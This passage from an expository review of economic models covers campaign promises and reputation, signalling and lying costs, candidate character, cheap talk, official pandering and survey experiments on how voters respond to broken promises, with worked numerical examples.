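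Each voter is therefore acting in her own interest at every election, but the punishment leaves voters as a group worse off. When one candidate is discredited, the other only has to match the discredited candidate's ideal policy, and the median voter loses everything that credible promises had gained her. Her loss is larger when promises had brought policy closer to her ideal. The average policy goes from 0.22 away from her ideal to 0.33 away at a discount factor of 0.6, and from 0.05 away to 0.33 away at 0.7. Voters would do better if they could all agree to forgive the candidate and start again, but if candidates expected that, they would have no reason to keep their promises.

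Voters also have to coordinate. The same model always has an equilibrium in which they ignore every promise, and others in which they believe only small ones. Aragonès and colleagues argue that a promise helps voters settle on a common standard. Without one, some voters may see a policy of 0.32 as a betrayal and others as a fair compromise. If the candidate publicly promises 0.32, they all know what to expect. This works best for definite promises, because a vague one such as "fair rents" gives voters no common test.

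*The Emergence of Political Accountability* (Bidner and Francois, 2013) shows that citizens are more willing to punish abuse of office when they expect citizens to punish it in future. Removing a bad leader is worthwhile only if her successor will behave better for fear of the same treatment. Places with the same formal institutions can therefore have very different standards of conduct. When the model includes periods in which some voters will not tolerate abuse, a series of good leaders can raise the standard permanently, but bad leaders cannot lower it. The second half of this result is surprisingly optimistic and depends on how the paper models changes in norms.

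### The last term

Reputation cannot make promises credible if everyone knows which election will be the last. Voters ignore all promises in that election because the winner will not face them again. The winner of the previous election therefore gains nothing from a good reputation, so she breaks her promise too, and voters foresee this. The same reasoning applies to each earlier election in turn, back to the first. The model of Aragonès and colleagues avoids this result because there is always some chance of another election.

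A political party can outlast its members and so may restore the incentive. In Alesina and Spear's model, a president serves one term while a younger member of her party waits to run next. The younger politician rewards the president for being moderate, because moderation helps the party win. The reward must make up for what the president gives up. If the winner in the rent example were in her last term, her successor would have to offer her a reward worth at least 0.18, perhaps support for a later appointment. The successor in turn expects a reward from the next generation. If she doubts that it will come, she offers no reward herself, and every president follows her own ideal policy.

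In their survey *The Political Economy of Dynamic Elections*, Duggan and Martinelli (2017) conclude that repeated elections reduce the commitment problem and that term limits weaken this effect. Some of the effect remains if voters are unsure what an official wants, because they can learn something from her first term about how she would use a second. In the two-period model in their paper *Electoral Accountability and Responsive Democracy*, first-term officials sometimes make little effort and sometimes an extreme effort, even though everybody knows that the second term is the last.

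Evidence from American mayors also suggests that the prospect of another term matters. *Electoral Accountability and Control in US Cities* studies recent elections in large cities where mayors may serve only two terms. It attributes more of the mayors' responsiveness to their effort than to voters' selection of better mayors. If so, a good mayor who wins re-election is still able, but has less reason to work for voters because she cannot run again.

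## Models in which voters cannot see a candidate's real views

In Aragonès and colleagues' model of repeated elections, everybody knows what each candidate wants, and voters are unsure only whether she will keep her word. Real voters usually have to infer a candidate's views from her platform, but a candidate with unpopular views can announce the same platform as one who agrees with the voters.

When voters cannot see a candidate's real views, economists treat the election as a *signalling game*, in which voters draw conclusions about those views from what she announces. The voters know how common each kind of candidate is and what each kind gains by lying, so they can distrust a popular platform before catching anyone in a lie. In Sun and colleagues' model, by contrast, voters trust every newcomer completely.

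### Pooling and separation

Suppose half of all candidates are moderates and half are extremists, and only the candidate herself knows her type. If elected, a moderate carries out a policy at distance 0.2 from what the median voter wants, and an extremist carries out one at distance 0.8. Two candidates compete, and the median voter decides who wins.

If both types announce 0.2, they are *pooling*. The median voter learns nothing and can do no better than choose at random, so the winner's policy is on average 0.5 away from her. If moderates announce 0.2 and extremists announce 0.8, they are *separating*. She then gets an extremist only when both candidates are extremists, which happens in one election in four, and the average distance falls to 0.35.

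Separation fails if lying carries no penalty. An honest extremist never beats a moderate and beats another extremist half the time, so her chance of winning is 1/4. If she announced 0.2 instead, she would beat every honest extremist and tie with every moderate, raising her chance to 3/4. Every extremist therefore lies, and voters are right to ignore what candidates say.

### When bigger lies cost more

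*A Model of Electoral Competition with Incomplete Information* (Banks, 1990) added a penalty for lying. The winner incurs it if her platform differs from her true position, and it grows with the distance between the two.

In the two-type example, let c be the cost of the extremist's lie as a share of the value of office. If other extremists are honest, lying brings her 3/4 × (1 − c), compared with 1/4 for honesty, so separation is possible if c is at least 2/3. If they all lie, an honest extremist loses every election, because the median voter prefers a candidate who might be a moderate. She will then lie too, unless c is above 1. When c is between 2/3 and 1, extremists may therefore all be honest or all lie, depending on what they expect one another to do.

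Whether an extremist lies depends on how large the lie would have to be. Suppose lying reduces the extremist's utility by k times the distance between their true position and the moderate platform. If k is 1, extremists less than 0.67 away from the moderates always copy them. If k is 2, only those less than 0.33 away always do so, and those more than 0.5 away always tell the truth. As k rises, the most extreme candidates therefore reveal their positions first, while those closer to the moderates keep copying them.

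However high the cost of lying, some candidates with different views will probably still pool on the same platform. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, which models one speaker and one listener rather than an election, Navin Kartik proved that speakers almost always exaggerate and that some always pool on the most favourable claims. In an election, the most favourable claim is the median voter's position. Candidates can shade their platforms towards it to look better than slightly more extreme rivals, but those who are already close to it have little room to move, so they bunch together there.

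Voters in these models need to know how large the penalty for lying is and how common each type of candidate is. They benefit only if the penalty is large enough to change what extremists say. A smaller penalty hurts dishonest winners but doesn't help voters choose between candidates.

The moderates' advantage also depends on how candidates behave after the election. Asako (2011), in *Campaign Promises as an Imperfect Signal*, points out that winners in Banks's model always implement their true positions and losers don't care about policy. In Asako's own model, losers do care about policy, and the winner chooses a policy between her platform and her true position because the penalty for breaking a promise grows with the size of the breach. An extremist loses more than a moderate if her opponent wins, because the opponent's policy is further from what she wants, so she will concede more to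 prevent it.

Suppose winners carry out a policy halfway between their platform and their true position, and the true positions are 0.4 for moderates and 1 for extremists. A moderate who announces 0.2 will carry out 0.3, while an extremist who copies her will carry out 0.6. Another extremist announces 0, which is further than a moderate would go, so voters recognise her as an extremist but know she will carry out 0.5. If more than two thirds of the candidates who announce 0.2 are extremists, the median voter does better with the extremist who announces 0. Asako finds that moderates are never more likely to win than extremists in this model, whereas they can be in Banks's.

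### When some candidates lie more easily than others

In Banks's model, candidates differ in their views but all mind lying equally. Steven Callander and Simon Wilkie (2007) let candidates differ in how much they mind lying as well. As Kartik and McAfee (2007) describe that model in *Signaling Character in Electoral Competition*, some candidates do not mind lying at all, and others mind it more the bigger the lie. All of them carry out their true positions if elected.

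A simplified version, in which the second group never lies, shows how voters respond. Suppose a pool of 60 politicians contains 48 who will say anything and 12 who are honest. In each group, a third have true positions at distance 0 from the median voter, a third at 0.4 and a third at 1.

If all 48 liars announced 0, they would be joined there by only four honest politicians. The average true distance of those 52 people would be 0.43. A candidate who announced 0.4 would have to be honest, so the median voter would prefer her. Some liars would therefore switch to 0.4, until neither platform had an advantage:

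| Platform | Honest politicians | Liars | Share who are honest | Average true distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 45 | 8% | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 3 | 57% | 0.43 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 100% | 1 |

If two candidates are drawn at random from a large pool with these proportions, a liar wins 53% of the time and an honest candidate 37%. The gap comes entirely from the honest politicians at distance 1, who admit to a very unpopular view that a liar would hide, and who win about 3% of the time. Honest politicians at 0 and 0.4 do as well as liars.

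When four politicians in five are liars, the average policy is 0.43 away from the median voter, compared with 0.24 if all politicians were honest and 0.47 if none were. Voters therefore lose most of the benefit of a campaign, even though on average they are not fooled.

The full model has the same main features. According to Kartik and McAfee, the median voter does not always choose the candidate whose platform is closest to her own position, and she takes a more extreme platform as a sign that the candidate is probably averse to lying. Candidates who are averse to lying also shade the truth somewhat, because their aversion is limited.

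In *Political Machinations* (2016), an article by Chipman for Stanford's business school, Callander says there is "a natural limit to the effectiveness of lying". If every candidate repeats public opinion, one who is slightly more extreme can stand out as sincere. Politicians who lie still win more often in this kind of model, but not always. A caption in the article overstates the limit by suggesting that they win less often.

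### Character as a reason to vote for an unpopular platform

In Kartik and McAfee's own model, voters have a separate reason to care about honesty. Winners have to carry out their platforms, but they also make decisions that voters can't observe, such as how to deal with special interests. Some candidates have *character*, meaning they announce the platform they believe in, however it affects their chances. The others choose the platform most likely to win. Voters like platforms close to their own views, and they also like character, but they can't see which candidates have it.

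If every candidate without character announced exactly the median voter's position, a rival who announced something slightly different would reveal that she had character. Voters would like her platform almost as much and be certain of her character, so she would win. Candidates without character therefore have to announce a range of positions, and some choose unpopular ones to look sincere.

How far they spread follows from a simple condition. Suppose a platform at distance x costs the median voter x², and certainty that a candidate has character is worth λ to her. Candidates without character will use several platforms only if all of them are equally attractive to her. So for some constant V,

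λ × (chance of character, given the platform) − x² = V.

The probability that a candidate has character must therefore be (V + x²)/λ, which rises with distance from the centre. Suppose a fifth of candidates have character, the platforms of those candidates are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and λ is 1. Then V is about 0.07. A candidate who announces the median position has a 7% chance of having character. The chance is 32% at distance 0.5 and 88% at 0.9. Beyond 0.96, voters are certain that a candidate has character but reject her because her platform is too far from what they want.

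An unpopular platform is therefore evidence of honesty, but not proof. About two thirds of the candidates at distance 0.5 are people without convictions imitating those who have them. Kartik and McAfee also show that a candidate without character always wins at least as often as one with it.

When voters care more about character, they elect hardly any more candidates who have it. If the weight they put on character (λ) rises from 1 to 10 in the example, the proportion of candidates without character who announce a platform within 0.25 of the median falls from 66% to 30%, because imitating sincere candidates becomes more worthwhile. The median voter therefore gets worse platforms, while the proportion of winners with character stays at about a fifth. She gains, however, if more candidates have character to begin with.

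Kartik and McAfee give three political examples. George W. Bush won the 2004 presidential election with a platform well to the right of the centre, and many people put his victory down to his apparent conviction. In 1999, John McCain told Republicans in Iowa that he would say things they did not want to hear, and then attacked the ethanol subsidies that were popular there. In Belgium, the Flemish Liberal Party held a public poll before the 1994 election, promised the platform that most people preferred and lost badly. In 1999 it offered a less centrist platform without such a poll and won. The party had in effect copied the majority in 1994, so the case fits the theory. But many other things can change in five years, and Kartik and McAfee present character as only one part of the explanation.

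The argument does not require binding platforms. Under some conditions, similar results hold when winners can adopt any policy they like and voters care only about policy. Voters then value character because they can tell from an honest candidate's platform what she will do, as with the 12 honest politicians above.

Voters must have a good estimate of the share of candidates who are honest, and that share may depend on political incentives. Fehrler, Fischbacher and Schneider (2019) modelled people competing to become candidates, and in their laboratory experiment those more willing to break campaign promises were more likely to reach office.

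#### Changing position during a campaign

Voters who look for character may also penalise a candidate for moving towards them. *Strategic flip-flopping in political competition* (Fournier, Grillo and Tsodikovich, 2023) studies candidates who take positions, learn where the median voter stands and can then adjust. Voters believe the new position but dislike the change. Their opinion of a candidate falls by the square of the distance between her new position and theirs, plus an amount proportional to the square of the change.

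With a = 1, a candidate does best by moving halfway to the median voter's position. If she starts at distance 1, she ends at 0.5, but the median voter likes her only as much as a consistent candidate at about 0.71. Moving still helps her, so the penalty limits flip-flopping without ending it. Flexibility also remains valuable, since Fournier and colleagues find that a candidate loses if voters punish her much more than her rival for changing position, even when the news about voters favours her.

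The penalty for changing position is the same whether a candidate drops a false platform and admits her true position or does the reverse.

### Why voters may elect someone who admits to disagreeing

The signals described so far work because some candidates dislike lying. Kartik and Van Weelden (2017) show in *Informative Cheap Talk in Elections* that voters can learn something from candidates' statements even if no candidate minds lying and no statement is binding. This is because an elected official may distort her decisions to convince voters that she shares their views, but she has no reason to do so if she admitted during the campaign that she doesn't.

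Suppose the town's next building project is worth between −1 and 1 to the voters, with all values equally likely, and only the elected official learns the value. A *congruent* official, who wants what the voters want, builds whenever the value is above 0. A keen builder, who likes construction for its own sake, builds whenever it is above −0.2. Rejecting a project therefore makes an official look more congruent, so an official who worries about her reputation sets a higher bar for building. The table shows the voters' average loss at several bars, compared with perfect decisions. In the last three rows, the official is equally likely to be of either type.

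| Official | Bar if congruent | Bar if a keen builder | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known keen builder | – | −0.2 | 0.0100 |
| Type unknown, no worry about reputation | 0 | −0.2 | 0.0050 |
| Type unknown, slight worry | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0025 |
| Type unknown, strong worry | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0425 |

A slight worry helps the voters because it restrains the keen builder more than it distorts the congruent official's decisions. A strong worry makes both types turn down good projects, and once it pushes the congruent official's bar above about 0.27, voters would rather have the known keen builder. Kartik and Van Weelden illustrate this with Richard Nixon's opening to China. Nixon was a known anti-communist and could do it without looking soft on communism, while a president who feared looking soft might not have dared.

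This preference gives some candidates a reason to be frank. In Kartik and Van Weelden's main equilibrium, congruent candidates always say that they agree with the voters. Non-congruent candidates falsely claim to agree just often enough to leave voters indifferent between a candidate who claims to agree and one who admits to disagreeing. Suppose half of all candidates are congruent, and voters would be indifferent if 80% of those who claim to agree really did. Then one non-congruent candidate in four makes the false claim.

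When one candidate claims to agree with voters and the other admits to disagreeing, the one who admits it wins more than half the time. Otherwise nobody would admit to disagreeing, because an official who has done so can't earn a good reputation in office, while one whose views are in doubt still can.

The equilibrium exists only if candidates care a lot about their reputation and even more about winning, and if the disagreement is small enough for voters to tolerate a frank opponent. Kartik and Van Weelden note that this equilibrium could not arise in Maskin and Tirole's model, where a non-congruent official with no reputation to protect always takes the worst action for the voters.

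Voters end up exactly as well off as they would be with a known non-congruent official. In the example with strong worry, an informative campaign would cut their loss from 0.0425 to 0.0100. But if very few candidates are congruent, voters would do better without information, because officials would then distort their decisions only slightly. Information makes a claim of agreement more believable, and the candidate who makes that claim has more of a reputation to protect. There is always an equilibrium in which voters ignore everything candidates say.

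Candidates may also know facts that voters lack, such as what a policy would do. In *Information Revelation in Constant-Sum Games*, Kartik, Squintani and Tinn (2025) model one such election and prove that when two informed candidates care only about winning, voters can do no better than if they made the best use of one candidate's information.

### Promises that reveal part of the truth

All these models have a median voter. In *Partially Revealing Campaign Promises*, Panova (2017) models an electorate without one, divided into minorities that each want something at the others' expense. An earlier version, *Campaign Promises and Political Factions* (Panova, 2008), covers the case of three equal groups and two elections.

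In the town, the groups could be tenants who want a rent subsidy, commuters who want a bus lane and sports fans who want a stadium. Each candidate belongs to one group, but voters don't know which. Voters want an official from their own group, because in her last term she will do only what her group wants.

A candidate who is a tenant promises the subsidy and one other project, say the bus lane. Her promises are partly informative, because voters can rule out the third group but still think she is equally likely to be a tenant or a commuter. If she promised only the subsidy, she would win over only the tenants. If she promised everything, she would reveal nothing, and a rival who promised two projects would look better to two of the three groups.

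She keeps her word because of the same uncertainty. At the next election she faces an untried challenger, who has a 1/3 chance of belonging to each group. As long as tenants and commuters both think she has a 1/2 chance of being one of them, both prefer her to the challenger. If she pays the subsidy but cancels the bus lane, the commuters conclude that she is a tenant and vote for the challenger, and she loses by two groups to one.

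The model by Aragonès and colleagues relies on an endless series of elections and on voters who stop believing anyone who breaks a promise. In Panova's model, politicians keep promises with only two elections. Voters support the candidate who is more likely to belong to their own group, without aiming to punish anyone, so their threat to desert a politician who breaks her promises is believable. However, voters need to know how large the groups are and what each one wants, and to remember what the politician promised.

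Keeping a promise can harm the town. In Panova's model, officials learn the cost of each project only after the election. Suppose the bus lane is worth 1.5 to commuters and turns out to cost the other two groups 1 each. The lane does more harm than good, but an official who promised it will still build it if she values another term more than avoiding the loss. Without the promise, she would have been freer to choose a project with lower costs. Kartik and Van Weelden note that voters in Panova's model can be worse off with informative promises than with meaningless ones.

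In the 2008 version, politicians from two groups can also escape voters' discipline by forming a faction. A member in office can then break her promise, do what her own group wants and stand down, leaving the seat to a colleague whom the voters of both groups still support.

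## Models of officials who decide against their own judgement to be re-elected

An official who knows more than the voters can harm them by doing what they want. In 1950 Earl Warren, the governor of California, proposed a law requiring all state employees to swear that they were not communists. Seven months earlier he had denounced a plan to make university teachers sign loyalty oaths. By the time he proposed the law, he faced a difficult re-election campaign, his opponent was making an issue of communist infiltration, and polls showed that the public was frightened. Snyder (2011) reports Kenneth Shotts's view that Warren knew the law violated the spirit of the First Amendment and would probably not work.

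Voters encourage this kind of pandering if they reward officials for agreeing with the majority on a question where the majority may be wrong.

### A popular decision that may be wrong

Maskin and Tirole's model has two terms, with one yes-or-no decision in each. Suppose the town's mayor decides alone, and her first decision is whether to adopt the rent cap. The voters all want affordable flats but don't know whether a cap would help. They believe the probability that it would is p, which is above one half, so adopting the cap is the popular decision. The mayor knows whether it would help. With probability π she is congruent, meaning that she wants what is right for the voters. Otherwise she wants the opposite. After the first term the voters either keep her or replace her with a newcomer, who is congruent with the same probability. There is no election after the second term, so whoever serves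 it does as she prefers.

The mayor's behaviour depends on her *office value* v, the value to her of a second term divided by the value of taking her preferred decision now. If her preferred decision is worth 1, the perks of office are worth 1 and her discount factor is 0.8, then v is 0.8 × (1 + 1) = 1.6, or 0.8 without the perks.

Suppose voters can't find out before the election whether the cap was right, and they keep the mayor only if she adopts it. A mayor who would rather reject the cap gets 1 if she rejects it and loses her post, and v if she adopts it and stays. Every mayor then adopts the cap if v is above 1, whatever she knows or wants, and follows her own preference if v is below 1.

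The voters have good reason to behave this way when v is below 1. Suppose the cap is right with probability p = 60% and a new mayor is congruent with probability π = 70%. Congruent mayors adopt the cap when it is right (42% of cases), and non-congruent mayors adopt it when it is wrong (12%). A mayor who adopts it is therefore congruent with probability 42/54, or 78%, and one who rejects it with probability 61%. The 70% probability for a newcomer is between the two.

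When v is above 1, all mayors act alike, so the voters learn nothing and have no reason to prefer keeping a mayor to replacing one. Maskin and Tirole resolve this by adding a few officials who care little about office and follow their own preferences, so the popular decision is again slight evidence of congruence. Osborne (2025), in *Models in Political Economy*, proves that a version with such officials has only one equilibrium, in which everyone who cares enough about office panders.

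### Referendums, politicians and judges

Maskin and Tirole compare three ways to take the two decisions: a referendum on each, an elected "politician", and an unelected "judge" who serves both terms. Each decision is right with probability p in a referendum and π under a judge. A politician who values office highly follows public opinion in her first term, and whoever holds the post in the second term follows her own preference, which gives p + π right decisions on average. The last row of the table uses the formula π × (1 + π + 2p(1 − π)).

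| Who decides (70% of officials congruent) | Right decisions out of two if voters are right 60% of the time | If voters are right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Referendum | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| Judge | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Politician, office value above 1 | 1.30 | 1.50 |
| Politician, office value below 1 | 1.44 | 1.53 |

A politician who badly wants to stay in office is never the best choice. If p is the probability that voters are right and π the probability that a judge is right, her expected number of correct decisions out of two is p + π, which always lies between 2p for a referendum and 2π for a judge. She does better than a judge only when voters are more likely to be right than the judge, and a referendum then does better still. A politician who acts on her own views always does better than a judge, since voters can use the first decision to replace some of the non-congruent officials.

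Real politicians probably differ in how much they want office. Osborne gives a formula for a mixed group, and in the first column of the table a judge does better unless more than about 70% of politicians place a low value on office. Osborne also writes in the draft that judges do better when officials are likely to disagree with the voters and the right policy is very uncertain. The first condition is backwards, because by the draft's own formula judges do better only when officials are more likely than not to agree with the voters.

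The model also suggests which decisions to leave to politicians and which to judges. A politician is less likely to pander on a question that matters a great deal to her, such as whether to go to war. If a decision is worth twice as much to her as usual, her office value for that decision falls by half, from 1.6 to 0.8 in the example. Technical questions that take effort to answer are better left to judges, because a politician has little reason to find the right answer when acting on an unwelcome one would lose her the post. She would gain more from paying for an opinion poll to learn what voters want.

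Maskin and Tirole then drop the assumption that all voters want the same thing. A politician who wants to stay in office sides with the majority even when she knows this will harm a minority more than it benefits the majority. Judges are the best decision-makers when this danger is large, and referendums work best when it is small. Maskin and Tirole suggest that the American constitution divides decisions roughly this way, because the courts decide when a guaranteed right is at stake.

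### When voters learn the result in time

These results make elections look bad partly because voters never learn whether the first decision was right. If they did, an official's wish to stay in office could benefit them. In the extreme case where voters are certain what is right for them, an official who follows their opinion does them no harm. Osborne shows that in this case an official with opposed views will do what voters want in her first term if she values office enough. If elections continue indefinitely and officials are patient, she may do so in every term.

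In the intermediate case, voters learn with probability q before the election whether the decision was right. If they learn, they keep the mayor only if it was. A congruent mayor who knows that the cap is a mistake may now survive if she rejects it, so she gets 1 + vq from rejecting it and v(1 − q) from adopting it. All mayors can therefore keep pandering only if v(1 − 2q) is at least 1. The table continues the case with p at 60%, π at 70% and an office value of 1.6.

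| Chance that voters learn the result in time | What mayors do in the first term | Right decisions out of two |
|---|---|---|
| Below 19% | All may adopt the cap regardless | 1.30 if they do |
| 19% to 62.5% | Congruent mayors do what is right; non-congruent ones do so a third of the time when the cap is right | 1.53 at a 40% chance |
| Above 62.5% | All do what is right | 1.70 |

Maskin and Tirole call the behaviour in the last row *forward-looking pandering*, because the mayor is trying to do what voters will approve of once they know the result. The voters gain, though she may be acting against her own wishes. With good information, elections discipline non-congruent officials, and in the middle range they also help to remove them. A judge offers neither benefit and would achieve 1.40 here whatever the voters learn.

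### Popular incumbents, close races and the press

Shotts, Brandice Canes-Wrone and Michael Herron had developed the contrast between pandering and leadership in *Leadership and Pandering* (2001). In their model, as Maskin and Tirole describe it, voters look for competence rather than shared preferences, and more competent officials have better information. Whether an official panders depends on how she compares with her challenger and on how likely voters are to learn the results of her policy before they vote.

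A simplified example shows why an incumbent's standing matters. She is 80% sure that the unpopular policy is right, and voters have a 50% chance of learning which policy is right before the election.

| Incumbent's standing | When she wins | Chance of winning with the popular policy | With the unpopular policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far ahead | Unless voters learn she was wrong | 60% | 90% |
| Close race | Popular policy: unless voters learn she was wrong. Unpopular policy: only if they learn she was right | 60% | 40% |
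| Far behind | Only if voters learn she was right | 10% | 40% |

The official has a reason to pander only in the close race, and not even then if voters have more than a 62.5% chance of learning the truth. The link between close races and pandering fits the finding, reported by Newswise, that presidents with approval ratings well above or below average are the most inclined to take unpopular positions.

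Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts also found that an official who is far behind and needs a visible success can sometimes gain by choosing a policy that is both unpopular and bad for the voters. Suppose she thinks the popular policy is right with probability 60%, but voters have only a 20% chance of seeing how it turns out, compared with 50% for the unpopular one. The popular policy would get her re-elected with probability 12% (60% × 20%) and the unpopular one with probability 20% (40% × 50%). She therefore chooses the unpopular policy, and voters may think she is being courageous.

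Snyder describes a later model by Scott Ashworth and Shotts in which a press that tells voters whether an official was right usually reduces pandering, but not always. Even unbiased commentators make mistakes. An official in a close race who takes the unpopular side needs them to confirm that she was right, so she may choose the popular side if she fears that they will wrongly criticise her.

Commentators who criticise an official only on overwhelming evidence can sometimes reduce pandering, because she can do what she thinks right without fear of mistaken criticism. This can work only if voters still give some weight to these commentators' approval.

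### Divided voters and informed voters

*Ideology and Information in Policymaking* (Morelli and Van Weelden, 2011) extends Maskin and Tirole's model to voters who disagree about policy. In some cases, all voters would want the same policy if they knew the facts. In others, a majority prefers one policy and a minority the other. Officials know the facts, and each shares the views of one group. When an official takes the unpopular decision, voters wonder whether she has seen facts that justify it or shares the minority's views.

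Let σ be the probability that the facts favour the unpopular policy for everyone. The facts favour the popular policy for everyone with the same probability. If officials act sincerely, voters will draw these conclusions:

| Share of officials who side with the majority | σ | Chance that she sides with the majority after a popular decision | After an unpopular decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 97% | 69% |
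| 70% | 20% | 90% | 37% |
| 70% | 40% | 78% | 61% |

An unpopular decision is far more damaging when the electorate is divided (second row) than when it is more united (first row), so officials in a divided electorate are more tempted to pander. But when σ is 20% and the majority is below two thirds, a larger minority makes it harder to sustain an equilibrium in which everyone panders.

The voters in the third row are less informed, and the damage is much smaller because they find it easier to believe that the official knows something they don't. Better-informed voters can therefore cause more pandering, and Morelli and Van Weelden show that this can leave all voters worse off, including the majority. Their result differs from Maskin and Tirole's because voters who learn afterwards how a decision turned out can reward an official for being right, while those who start with firmer opinions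 are quicker to suspect anyone who disagrees.

### Candidates who commit to a policy before the election

*Polarization and pandering in common-interest elections* (McMurray, 2022) models a campaign in which everybody wants the best policy for society, but voters have different evidence about what it is. Two candidates, who have no evidence of their own, commit to platforms.

Suppose the town needs a flood barrier. Its best height is equally likely to be anywhere on a scale from −1 to 1, and the harm from a wrong height equals the square of the error. If both candidates propose 0, the average harm is 0.33, and voters cannot use their evidence because the proposals are identical. If one candidate proposes −0.5 and the other 0.5, a large electorate almost always picks the better proposal, and the average harm falls to 0.08.

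Candidates who care only about the town choose these separate platforms. A candidate's platform matters only if she wins, and if she wins by proposing a high barrier, it will be because most voters had evidence for one. But each candidate can gain votes by moving towards the centre, since voters with weak evidence hold moderate opinions. In the table, winning has a value of 1 when it makes up for a policy one unit above or below the best height.

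| Value of winning | Platforms in a very large election | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 and 0.50 | 0.083 |
| 0.25 | −0.44 and 0.44 | 0.087 |
| 1 | −0.25 and 0.25 | 0.146 |
| 2 or more | 0 and 0 | 0.333 |

In McMurray's model, catering to the centre does serious harm only when candidates want very badly to win. The better platform nearly always wins a large election, so a small step towards the centre rarely changes the result. McMurray still thinks that actual polarisation looks excessive. Real elections also differ from the model in that they are often close, whereas a large electorate in the model should usually clearly favour one side.

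Candidates with their own evidence may instead exaggerate it. Kartik and colleagues, in the paper that limits voters to one candidate's information, also show why honest platforms are unstable. Suppose the best height now follows a bell curve around 0, and each candidate has a separate measurement that is as reliable as the voters' initial belief. A candidate who measures 2 should propose 1, halfway between her measurement and 0, and one who measures 1 should propose 0.5. Voters who work out both measurements from the platforms will average them with their initial belief to get (0 + 2 + 1)/3 = 1, so they elect the first candidate. The more extreme proposal tends to win because two measurements pointing the same way justify a bolder policy than either does alone.

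Each candidate therefore gains by exaggerating her evidence, which Kartik and colleagues call *anti-pandering*. In one equilibrium, both candidates propose two thirds of what they measured, and voters are indifferent between them. The average squared errors below assume that the initial uncertainty has a variance of 1.

| How candidates use their measurements | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Both propose 2/3 of the measurement (equilibrium) | 0.56 |
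| One proposes 1/2 and always wins, while the other's platform reveals nothing (equilibrium) | 0.50 |
| Both propose 1/2, and voters pick the better platform | 0.41 |
| Both propose 0.44, and voters pick the better platform | 0.40 |

The candidates in the last row pander a little, since they stay closer to what voters believed at the start than their own evidence warrants. This helps because voters tend to elect the candidate with the more extreme measurement, which is often extreme partly by chance. However, candidates who care only about winning would not keep to this strategy, and the gain over honest proposals is small. The result also depends on having a range of policies. Kartik and colleagues note that candidates have an incentive to pander in an earlier model by Paul Heidhues and Johan Lagerlöf, where there are only two policies and so no room to exaggerate.

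### What a penalty should punish

A voter who punishes officials for departing from public opinion creates the incentive to pander that Maskin and Tirole model. Sun and colleagues' credibility rule instead compares a representative's votes only with her own platform. Under this rule, a mayor who campaigned against the rent cap and then rejects it keeps her full credibility, however popular the cap is. A similar rule would have counted against Warren, who reversed a public position.

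But a candidate who badly wants office will promise the cap to win, and a strong penalty will then hold her to it. Maskin and Tirole consider the extreme case in which candidates make promises before the second term and winners must carry them out. If candidates will promise anything to win, both decisions follow public opinion. The average number of right decisions then falls from 1.30 to 1.20 when voters are right 60% of the time, but rises from 1.50 to 1.60 when they are right 80% of the time. Enforcing promises moves pandering from office to the campaign, and whether this makes decisions worse depends on whether voters or officials are more likely to be right.

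Binding promises work much better if candidates promise only what they want to do, which requires candidates who would rather lose than carry out a policy they oppose. Most candidates are congruent, so voters can then choose the policy that more of them promise. With nine candidates, each congruent with probability 70%, that policy is right about 90% of the time.

A penalty based on how officials vote also misses what they say to one another in private. *Individual accountability, collective decision-making* models legislators who each have some evidence about the best policy and deliberate before choosing one. Under certain conditions, they misrepresent their evidence to persuade colleagues to adopt a popular policy. A councillor who does this can still vote exactly as she promised and so keep her credibility.

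The credibility rule is hardest to defend when an official learns something new after the election. If voters take a change of course as a sign of poor judgement, she may stick to a policy that she now knows is wrong. Suppose a councillor promises a bus lane that has an 80% chance of working. The lane is worth 1 to the town if it works and −1 if it doesn't, and after the election she learns from an engineer's report whether it will work. Without a penalty for breaking the promise, an honest councillor builds the lane only if it will work, which is worth 0.8 on average, while one who never wanted the lane builds nothing, which is worth 0. If the penalty is severe enough to make both keep the promise, both build the lane regardless of the report, and the average is 0.6. The penalty therefore helps the town only if more than a quarter of those who make the promise are insincere.

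Voters would do better still if they could read the report and excuse a broken promise when the report shows that the lane would fail. Both councillors would then build the lane only if it would work, and the town would get 0.8 from either. But if voters can't check the excuse, the insincere councillor will use it too. Maskin and Tirole see a role here for independent bodies that assess officials' performance, such as the American General Accounting Office. They tentatively suggest that such a body should not be elected, since it might then pander as well.

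## Experiments on how voters respond to broken promises and exposed falsehoods

A broken promise can mean that a politician lied or that circumstances changed, and voters often can't tell which. In *Promises made, promises kept?*, Schneider and Thomson (2026) tested how much the reason matters. In summer 2024 they surveyed 4,277 American adults about Gary Clark, an invented candidate for a state legislature. Clark always belonged to the respondent's preferred party. Some respondents read a clear promise from him that matched their own view on tax breaks for large companies, and others read a vague statement about helping the economy grow. Clark then won his seat and voted on a bill for new tax breaks, either as the respondent wanted or against their wishes.

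Half the respondents also read that the economy had changed since the campaign in a way that made their preferred policy harder to carry out. Those who opposed tax breaks, for example, read that companies were moving to countries with lower taxes. Everyone then rated Clark from 0 (dislike a great deal) to 10 (like a great deal).

| What Clark did | Average rating | Average rating after an economic shock |
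|---|---|---|
| Made a clear promise and kept it | 6.75 | 6.65 |
| Made a vague statement, then voted against the respondent's view | 4.89 | 5.31 |
| Made a clear promise and broke it | 4.37 | 4.81 |

Breaking the promise lowered Clark's rating by 2.38 points, mostly because respondents disliked how he voted. They also disliked him when he had promised nothing definite and then voted against their wishes. When he voted their way, they liked him just as much after a vague statement as after a clear promise. So about 1.9 points of the drop came from the vote, and only about half a point from having promised something else. The penalty for breaking the promise may be somewhat larger, because voters often read their own preferences into vague statements, and some respondents who heard one may have felt misled too.

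The economic shock reduced the drop from 2.38 to 1.84 points, a little under a quarter, so voters make some allowance for new circumstances, but not much. Respondents read about the shock as plain fact, and Schneider and Thomson expect an excuse to work even less well when it comes from the politician. Before the experiment, 64% of respondents did not agree that politicians can be right to break promises when circumstances change.

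The safest course for Clark was to avoid a clear promise, an option that candidates in Sun and colleagues' model don't have. Being vague didn't lower his rating when he voted as respondents wished, and when he voted against their wishes, it left his rating half a point higher than a clear promise did. Statements that leaned both ways protected him about as well.

### Politicians whom voters already know

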